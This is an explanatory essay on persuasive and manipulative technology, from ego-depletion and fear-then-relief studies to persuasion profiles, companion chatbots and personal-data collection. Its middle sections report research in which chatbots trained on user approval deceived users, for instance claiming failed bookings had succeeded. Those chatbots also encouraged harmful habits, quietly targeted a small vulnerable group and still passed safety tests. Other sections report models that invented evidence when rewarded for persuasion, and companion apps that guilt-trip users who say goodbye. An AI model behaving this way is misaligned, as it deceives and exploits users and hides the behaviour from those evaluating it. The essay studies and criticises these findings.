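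It is unknown whether any of this sold more beauty products. Wynn-Williams testified that people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy something, and that advertisers understand this, but the psychological claim needs its own evidence.

### Do tired or frightened people agree more?

Calo's doughnut example relies on the idea that willpower is a limited resource that runs down over the day. Psychologists call this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easier version, and then both do a second task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

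Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they succeed, and the effect shrank almost to zero.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis later coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People did an easy or a hard task involving the letter "e", then took a test of how quickly they could respond despite conflicting information. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Drummond and Philipp, 2017) reports that the effect was trivial and not significantly different from zero.

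Defenders of ego-depletion theory blame the failed replication on its first task. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to break the habit. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the replication left out the step that formed the habit, so it may not have depleted anyone. A later test at many sites used other methods, and Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, maintain that it settled nothing either. The defenders may be right that no experiment has refuted the theory, but an effect that large teams have such trouble producing is a poor basis for claims about how people respond to their phones late at night.

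None of these laboratories measured whether people agreed to requests, and crossing out letters for a few minutes is not much like working a double shift. So their experiments barely test the claim that tired people comply more. Even if a company's records show more acceptances at midnight, tiredness may not be the reason, because the people who play at midnight differ from those who play at noon. To find out, the company would have to randomly assign the hour of the request among people who play at both times.

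There is better evidence that sudden relief makes people more compliant. Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, frightened people and then removed the cause. In one study, jaywalkers in Poland heard a police whistle, turned round and found no police. In another, drivers who had parked illegally found what looked like a ticket under the wiper, but it turned out to be an advert for shampoo or an appeal for blood donors. Both groups were more likely than others to agree to fill in a questionnaire.

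A laboratory experiment separated the effect of relief from that of fear. Students expected electric shocks, and some then heard that the shock study was off for that week. While the students waited in the corridor, a young woman asked for help with a charity for an orphanage. The relieved students agreed most often. Dolinski (2011) emphasises in *Two for the seesaw* that those who still expected shocks agreed less often than students who had never been frightened.

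Dolinski's explanation is that fear starts one plan of action, relief cancels it, and for a short time people fall back on habits such as saying yes to a polite request. In a follow-up, a man grabbed shoppers by the shoulder from behind and turned out to be blind. When he simply apologised, 53% of them then agreed to a five-minute questionnaire, compared with 30% of shoppers he had left alone. When he also asked how long it was until a certain hour, which made them check their watches and calculate, only 30% agreed.

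Dolinski and his colleagues ran all these studies, the favours were small, and a person asked for them face to face. With those reservations, the results fit a game better than the Facebook case. A player who narrowly escapes losing and then sees a request is in a similar position to the jaywalker. An unhappy teenager is closer to the students who were still waiting for the shocks, and they became less compliant. But the favour those students were asked for did nothing to relieve their fear, whereas a beauty product is sold as a way to remove the feeling that the ad exploits. The experiments didn't test whether offering that kind of relief makes people more likely to comply.

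### Predicting a click and exploiting a vulnerability

A receptivity model estimates how likely people are to say yes, but not why they would. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* notes that a well-written dinner notification is wasted at 6 a.m. Sending it at 6 p.m. takes advantage of hunger, as the doughnut text does, but in a way that most people would welcome.

Calo describes how a company might deliberately look for customers' vulnerabilities. It would first model what a rational customer would do, then search millions of transactions for departures from that model. He concedes that the first step is probably infeasible, since what is rational differs from person to person. It would be easier to look for departures from a customer's own usual behaviour, label each one as good or bad for the company, and record the circumstances. When those circumstances recur, the company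 makes its offer, without needing to know why this works. Calo's example is people who pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. In a published reply, David Vladeck accepts Calo's account of the power of digital marketing, but he thinks some factors may reduce the risks and has more faith than Calo in regulators' existing powers.

A company that labels its customers' lapses in this way is plainly exploiting them. A company that sets its algorithm only to increase acceptances is a harder case. Suppose 10% of the puzzle game's players tap "Allow" when the panel appears at lunchtime, and 10% when it appears just after they narrowly avoid losing. An algorithm that counts taps will rate the two moments equally. Now suppose that, the next day, the game shows everyone who tapped "Allow" what they shared and offers to delete it. If 5% of the lunchtime group and 40% of the other group choose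 deletion, then 9.5% of all the players asked at lunchtime still agree a day later, compared with only 6% of those asked after nearly losing.

This check is imperfect, because many people won't bother to undo a choice they regret, and a few will change their minds for unrelated reasons. But a company can run it with data it already collects, and can reward its algorithm for agreement that lasts instead of for each tap. The algorithm would then learn to avoid moments when people agree but soon change their minds. If the company counts only taps, the algorithm will favor those moments, even if nobody intended it to. The same records can also be used to build a persuasion profile of which tactics work on each player.

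## Learning which tactic works on whom

A persuasion profile helps a company choose how to offer someone a product, whereas most personalised advertising chooses which product to offer. The same running shoes might come with an expert's recommendation for one customer and a warning that they have almost sold out for another. In the puzzle game, the panel could mention the millions of players who have already shared their contacts, or a bonus for sharing that ends tonight, and the game could record how each player responds to each message.

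### Persuasion profiles

Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, tested whether people differ enough to make such a record useful. They showed 179 students science fiction novels, each with a supposed reason for picking it. Some reasons appealed to authority, some to scarcity, and some to consensus, meaning what other people do ("Over a million copies sold!"). A few books had a neutral message for comparison. The students rated every book on ten-point scales, including how likely they would be to buy it.

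On average, authority and consensus raised the ratings, while scarcity had no significant effect. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students. This figure is probably too high, because each student saw only two books per tactic and the individual estimates are noisy. By a stricter test, consensus significantly lowered the ratings of 23 students, or about 13%, where chance alone would produce fewer than ten such results. Responding badly to one tactic didn't mean a student was harder to persuade in general, since some who gave books lower ratings when an authority recommended them rated other books higher for being popular.

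A passing mood could produce the same pattern, so Kaptein and Eckles had 70 students use a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart. The differences between people largely persisted. This second experiment had no neutral messages, so it shows that people keep responding better to one tactic than another, but not that the weaker tactic discourages them.

Age, gender and personality questionnaires explained only part of the variation. In *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues distinguish between profiles built from questionnaires and profiles built by observing behaviour. Companies can build the second kind much more easily, since few customers will fill in a personality test but all of them leave a record of what they clicked.

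A handful of clicks is weak evidence about anyone, so Kaptein and Eckles suggest starting from how other customers have responded. Suppose each tactic gets a yes 10% of the time across all customers, and the program gives that average the weight of 20 earlier messages (two yeses out of 20). A new customer then says yes to three of five authority messages and none of five scarcity messages. The program's estimates are

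authority: (2 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 20%

scarcity: (2 + 0) / (20 + 5) = 8%

The customer's record alone would have given 60% and 0%. A bandit algorithm, like the one that chooses Duolingo's reminders, would send this customer mostly authority messages and try scarcity occasionally in case the first results were luck.

Kaptein and Eckles didn't build and test such a program in these experiments, and rating a book is very different from buying one. Their results make it plausible that profiles work but don't show how much a shop would gain from them. Using a profile isn't always manipulative, since a customer may have good reason to trust expert reviews. But a profile, like an algorithm that counts only taps, doesn't distinguish that customer from one who panics at a countdown timer.

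### Training a chatbot on approval

A system that uses persuasion profiles chooses among tactics that somebody wrote, but a language model writes its own messages, so it can arrive at a tactic that nobody at the company thought of. This requires only a reward that the tactic happens to increase, and many chatbots already collect one by asking users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot trains on this kind of approval. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model scored its responses as those users might. Training then made the highest-scoring responses more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

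The experiments used four settings. In one, users described a problem such as drinking or gambling and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported the habit. In another, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky, and if they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the fourth, users asked about politics and liked the chatbot to agree with them.

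The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training, although nobody had instructed it to manipulate anyone. In the first setting, it encouraged drug use and violence. In the second, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or questioned whether they wanted to make the trip. It also left out the dangers of the risky activities and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became much more harmful after the same training.

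In these runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest preferred responsible advice. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which for the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' habits and to give nearly everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to target the 2% when the background did not describe them as gullible.

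### Why averages miss it

In an invented example, users give a chatbot a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Manipulation would raise that rate to 95% for 2% of users. The other 98% would dislike the same treatment, and their rate would fall to 40%.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates nobody | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everybody | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.411 |
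| Manipulates only the 2% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.607 |

Manipulating every user sharply lowers the chatbot's ratings, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the 2% gives the highest average rating, but only by 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. The training signal is much stronger than that, because in conversations with the 2% the manipulative response scores 0.35 higher, and training can change how the chatbot responds to those users without changing how it responds to the rest.

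A company comparing the new chatbot with the old one would need about 77,000 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.007. If it detected the difference, it would see a small rise in user satisfaction, which is normally a reason to release the new version.

Standard safety tests also failed to detect the problem in the experiments. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as before on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot that misbehaves only when it detects certain cues will usually pass a test that lacks those cues.

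### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

They also had another language model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered people away from booking at all. The reviewing model was worse at recognising this subtler manipulation, so filtering had selected for it.

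When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of justifying what they already want to do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so these passages are poor evidence of intent to manipulate.

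The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many real people give it. Testing real users would mean deploying chatbots that might encourage someone's addiction. Williams and colleagues point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

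### Real users and newer models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of good results in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users.

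So general approval from users outweighed testers' specific doubts. But the flattery was conspicuous, and people quickly complained. If a chatbot flattered only the 2% of users who responded well to it, hardly anyone would complain.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied which responses real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude reward. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These ratings suggest that real users give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. But the data are observational, come from self-selected users,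 and don't show that Claude learned to exploit anyone.

Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, but most users who had acted on a false belief endorsed by Claude still held that belief. The check described earlier, in which the puzzle game asks players the next day whether they want to delete what they shared, can therefore reveal regret but not a false belief that the player still holds.

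Paid evaluators' preferences are a weaker source of flattery than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot responses. People preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. The margin varied widely within these averages. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

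Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a chatbot can tailor its agreement to a user without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so some of the effect comes from social chat in general rather than from information about the user.

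Models can also be rewarded for persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. With a juror who started out sceptical, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One of the models used false information in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a sceptical one.

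Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. The most successful remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean examples to learn from, and penalties for unacceptable tactics, which reduced the problem but did not solve it. The exact numbers call for some caution because the same model acted as juror and identified which tactics the prosecutor had used. People also may not be swayed by the same fabrications.

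### Does personalisation make messages more persuasive?

All of this assumes that adapting to the person makes an agent more persuasive. It did with the simulated users, because the researchers gave them different preferences. It is disputed whether tailored messages persuade real people better than good general ones.

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked OpenAI's models to write messages for different psychological types, such as one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the first advert and introverts the second, even after learning that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant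 advantage for matched messages. Tailoring to openness and extraversion worked fairly consistently, while tailoring to agreeableness never did.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defend their earlier experiment, which found no such advantage. They had used a language model to tailor political messages to ten characteristics, including age, gender and party. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two members of the other team, objected that the model had barely personalised the messages and that simple demographics were a poor substitute for psychology. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the personalisation was slight, but reply that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns have, whereas few campaigns know how extraverted a voter is.

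In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue about politics with almost 77,000 British adults. They tried three kinds of personalisation. One gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with such opinions and with demographic and political details. The third used the same information to choose the most promising of several replies. Together these methods moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point. Personalisation therefore contributed very little to the average conversation's effect, which was about 9 points.

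Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come partly from different definitions and methods, and the designs do differ in several important ways.

Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared a matched message with a mismatched one. An introvert who prefers the quiet iPhone advert may simply dislike the loud one, in which case a plain advert might work just as well. Their last experiment included generic adverts. Participants were willing to pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome after reading an advert written for their most distinctive trait, but a similar test with Nike trainers found no significant difference. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), wrongly personalised charity appeals did worse than generic ones, but correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one study. A company with bad data about its customers might therefore do better not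 to personalise.

The two sides also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was or what they would pay, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions before and after. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version, the matched messages still received better ratings, but the effect on willingness to pay was no longer significant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes because people can admire an advert without changing their minds. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

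Format may also matter, because an advert can't respond to its reader and any tailoring has to happen beforehand. The chatbots in the 2025 study exchanged about seven messages with each person, and even the version without personal data could adapt to what the person wrote. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding personal data to a conversation that was already partly tailored.

Current evidence suggests that giving a chatbot someone's demographics or political views makes it little more persuasive, and that personality-matched adverts have a modest and uneven advantage. But neither group of studies tested the kind of persuasion profile that Kaptein and Eckles proposed, which is based on how the same person responded to earlier attempts.

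An average also can't show who was affected. A gain of 0.43 points could mean everybody moved by 0.43 points, or that 2% of people moved by more than 21 points and the rest not at all. Nothing in the results suggests the effect was so concentrated, but this would be very hard to detect with one or two conversations per person. To find out, researchers would have to try several tactics on the same people over several weeks, as Kaptein and Eckles did with books, and measure changes in what those people believe or do.

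## Emotional pressure and personal questions in chatbots

Unlike a pop-up, a chatbot can react to what the person has just said. If a player won't share contacts because their friends might get spam, the chatbot can reply that nobody will get spam. It can also use an apparent relationship to pressure the person. A game character who has chatted with the player every evening for a month could write that the refusal hurts. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such dark patterns "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

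The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, has published a broader catalogue. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns from the existing literature that could apply to chatbots, sorted into five groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | A chatbot promises to keep a secret, although company staff may read the chat |
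| Informationally misleading design | An app advertises a companion that "truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | A chatbot ends its answer with a teaser for the next one |
| False social and emotional connection | A chatbot implies that the user is neglecting it |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | A companion sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that only paying users can open |

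The 37 patterns that Joshi and colleagues list are possible ones, and the researchers did not find all of them in use. For example, they had no evidence that chatbot companies time adverts for when a user is vulnerable or make people pay to keep a companion's memories. Many of their other examples come from single conversations. They count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it, which is sensible for chatbots because a model can produce a guilt trip that no designer wrote.

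### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The best evidence on emotional pressure concerns the end of a conversation. Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the program one last chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for about 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". These expressions appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, though a word search is also more likely to find a match in a longer conversation.

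The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers classified the 1,200 replies by hand. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the apps were replying to a simulated user.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. Most commonly, in 34% of these replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, it implied that leaving would harm it emotionally, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16%, it appealed to the fear of missing out, for instance by mentioning a selfie the user hadn't seen. In 13%, the character held the user back, sometimes by "grabbing" their arm, and in 3% the chatbot continued as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The figures add up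 to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, used none.

Without Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. Including it lowers the figure to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues report 37.4% in their results but 43% in their abstract and "nearly half" in their closing discussion. The 43% doesn't match their own counts and is probably left over from an earlier draft. News reports therefore differ depending on which part of the paper they quote. Some also confuse replies with apps. A picture caption in Tangermann's *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* says almost half of the most popular apps use these tactics, while the article itself correctly says five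 out of six. HBS AI Institute's summary of the research, *The Prompt* (2026), gives the figure as "over one-third".

The audit doesn't show whether the companies planned these tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a possessive reply may come from a character that a user designed to be possessive. But the companies decide which characters to promote, and longer conversations can earn them more from adverts and subscriptions. The audit found none of these tactics in Flourish, which suggests they are avoidable, although a wellness app differs from a role-playing app in many other ways.

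Replika told WIRED that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. This only partly answers the study, because a chatbot can let users leave and still try to make them feel guilty for going, as happened in 62 of the 200 Replika conversations. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study.

### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues next ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults (rounded down to 3,300 in the abstract). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could then click an "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

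In the last of the three experiments, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended in one of the same five replies or a plainer neutral one. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table shows the two sets of results side by side.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
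|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) repeats the paper's claim that engagement after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold. That figure is for the number of messages, and it is so large mainly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

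Manipulation is also a less certain cause of the increase than the paper suggests. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while the others left something unanswered. A companion that asked whether the user wanted a reminder about a dentist appointment would probably also get more messages than one that said goodbye. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed an honest, useful control reply that still invited an answer. The participants were also told to leave after a compulsory 15 minutes, which isn't quite the same as wanting to leave.

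After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in behaviour went along with differences in each feeling. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase in engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the missing-out reply, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." Anger was linked to more messages and words under all five tactics, but not to more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving.

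The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person stated again that they were leaving. Around 43% of people answered politely, including more than half of those whom Jessie had accused of neglect. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening. Politeness was more common than either curiosity or open annoyance, yet it wasn't among the four feelings in the questionnaire. People who answer politely when a chatbot acts needy may not feel guilty, and may just be doing what they always do when someone seems upset.

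### How much depends on the relationship

The remaining experiment tested whether the curiosity hook works better after a longer chat. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye, and the hook worked equally well in both groups. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but didn't change enjoyment.

The most effective tactic in these experiments, arousing curiosity, barely depends on the user having a relationship with the chatbot. A pop-up announcing a mystery prize uses the same tactic. Joshi and colleagues show an ordinary assistant, ChatGPT, using it too when it ends an answer by offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it.

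Tactics that do depend on a bond, such as the accusation of neglect, had the smallest effects, but people had known the character using them for only 15 minutes. We can infer little from this about someone who has talked to the same companion for two years. Harvard Gazette mentions earlier research by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described the loss as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Guilt might well affect such people more strongly than it affected those who had just met Jessie, and a company could also charge them for keeping the companion they know, but the experiments don't settle either question.

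### What the tactics cost the company

Emotional pressure can cause resentment. Readers of the exchanges objected most to physical restraint and emotional neglect, and were more inclined to think that a company using these tactics deserved to be sued. One participant in the Jessie experiment posted the farewell on Reddit, where others called it "clingy" and compared it to abusive former partners.

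People who received the missing-out reply were no more likely to say they would leave the app, complain about it or want it punished than those who received a neutral farewell. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a podcast episode for Tech Policy Press, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this type of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different, since participants rated every tactic, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation but not minded it very much.

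These are the stated intentions of people imagining an app after reading two lines, so the real loss of users could be larger or smaller. But they show which tactics a company would probably keep. All five tactics look good to a company that measures only the length of conversations, but one that also counts the users it loses has a reason to drop the needy and threatening replies and keep the curiosity hook. Resentment therefore gives people some protection from crude pressure but very little from the curiosity hook, which worked best.

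### Questions that draw out personal information

A chatbot that keeps someone talking also collects more information about them. Many people respond to a personal revelation with one of their own, which psychologists call reciprocal self-disclosure. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested whether computers could make use of this tendency. People revealed more to a computer that gave some information about itself before asking about them than to one that only asked questions. They also rated the first computer more favourably. This happened even though its disclosures were dull, such as details of its performance, and were unlikely to make anyone think it had a private life.

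A companion chatbot can say things much closer to what a person would confide. Joshi and colleagues describe companions that claim to have watched a film and discuss what they liked about it. Such a remark invites the user to share their own tastes and memories, although the chatbot never watched the film and has disclosed nothing personal.

Follow-up questions are harder to judge. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture in a particular style, both chatbots asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. They class this as "Privacy Zuckering", or getting people to share more than they intended, but anyone recommending furniture needs to know whether it will fit. The same objection applies to an example in which ChatGPT explained some laboratory tests, then offered to interpret the user's own report and advised leaving out their name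 and ID number. A better test is whether the chatbot needs a detail to answer the question, and whether the company then uses it for anything else. Users can often judge the need from the conversation, but they never see the records that would show how the company uses the detail.

Memory makes a chatbot's personal questions feel more natural. A companion that asks how last week's job interview went seems interested in the user, and the answer gives the company more information about them. The chatbot can also use what users have confided to pressure them later. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that brings up a user's past loneliness to keep them in the conversation, though they present this as a risk, not something they observed.

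People may also misjudge who can read their chats. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they had a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul". Contractors for Meta have told Business Insider that they read intimate chats with its AI as part of their work. The chatbot's warm reply included a false assurance, so it deceived users as well as encouraging them to share personal data.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested several of these methods in a randomised trial with 502 people. They wrote four sets of instructions and applied each to three language models to make 12 chatbots, and each participant talked to one.

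The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect anything. The direct one asked for personal information at every turn. A third gave the user something useful before asking. The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted whatever the user said and assured them of confidentiality.

The three chatbots built to collect data got significantly more of it than the benign one. The reciprocal approach was the most effective, although Zhan and colleagues had expected the chatbot that traded help for information to collect the most. People also found the reciprocal chatbot the least risky of the three, and in many respects hardly riskier than the benign one. The larger model seemed to obtain more data than the smaller ones without making people more suspicious.

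King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press release about the trial, puts the increase at up to 12.5 times. Like the 14-fold rise in the farewell study, this is the largest result from several comparisons and has a low baseline. The benign chatbot wasn't designed to collect personal information, so much of the increase may come simply from asking. The comparison between the direct and reciprocal chatbots is better evidence about warmth, but the reciprocal one combined several techniques, so the trial can't show whether people responded to the sympathy, the stories or the promise of secrecy. Moon's experiment tested a single technique but used a far more primitive machine.

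The results on perceived risk are more worrying than the size of the increase in disclosure. People who are bluntly asked for their age and job at every turn can see what is happening and stop answering. Users of the reciprocal chatbot disclosed more but still felt little risk, so their sense of risk was a poor guide to how much they were giving away. A company that surveyed its users about privacy could therefore get reassuring answers from those who had disclosed the most.

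### Knowing that it is a machine

Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can work on people who are fully aware that they are talking to a chatbot, because the patterns draw on social habits such as returning a favour. Luria makes the same argument in Karpas's episode, saying that nearly all users know they are talking to AI and that knowing it doesn't change how the brain responds. Rose Guingrich, who studies people's relationships with chatbots, told Science Friday that people form friendships and romances with them while saying explicitly that a machine has no emotions.

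Emotional pressure from software predates chatbots. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that what a machine understands matters less than what it prompts people to do for it.

The experiments support part of the argument. De Freitas and colleagues told participants that Jessie was an AI, and the farewell tactics still worked. Moon's study didn't disguise its computer as a person either. So a machine can influence people even when they know it is one.

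Everyone in these experiments knew that Jessie was a machine, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with. The results therefore don't show that this knowledge makes no difference, and people might have stayed even longer if they had believed Jessie was human. Researchers could test this by sending identical messages to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that a machine was writing. The answer would matter for chatbot laws that rely on reminding users that they are talking to software, an approach that Luria thinks misses how people actually use chatbots.

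Knowing about the tactic may help more. According to HBS AI Institute, the farewell research also found that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate. Someone who recognises "one more thing" as a way to keep them in the chat has less reason to wonder what the thing is. Recognising the tactic doesn't prevent every response, though. The people who asked Jessie whether it was threatening them had recognised it, but they still sent another message.

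The farewell experiments included only adults. De Freitas and colleagues want similar research on adolescents, who make up a large share of companion chatbot users and may be more open to emotional influence.

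## Requests for personal data in children's games, apps and toys

At a computing conference in 1998, Daniel Berdichevsky led a discussion in which about a dozen people suggested good and bad uses of persuasive technology. One of the bad uses was an imaginary doll that coaxes secrets out of children for their parents. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander later used the doll as an example in their paper on design principles. In the 1998 version, the doll might begin by sharing secrets of its own. This would rely on reciprocal disclosure, which Moon's experiment later produced with an ordinary computer.

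The child confides in the doll as a friend, without knowing that anyone else will hear. The doll makes no threats and offers no prize. Parents have some claim to know what is troubling their child, but with the commercial products of the time, a company received the information and the parents usually didn't know.

### Children's websites in the 1990s

Montgomery and Pasnik (1996) described many such products in *Web of Deception*, the result of a six-month investigation by the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group in Washington. The website for the film *Batman Forever* asked children, as "good citizens of the Web", to help Commissioner Gordon with the Gotham Census. The questions included how likely they were to buy *Batman Forever* and *Apollo 13* on video. On Microsoft's online network, children who answered questions about themselves became "Splash Kids" and could win a portable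 CD player. After the investigators registered on the Kellogg's website as a five-year-old, they received a Valentine's Day email signed "Love, Snap! Crackle! Pop!"

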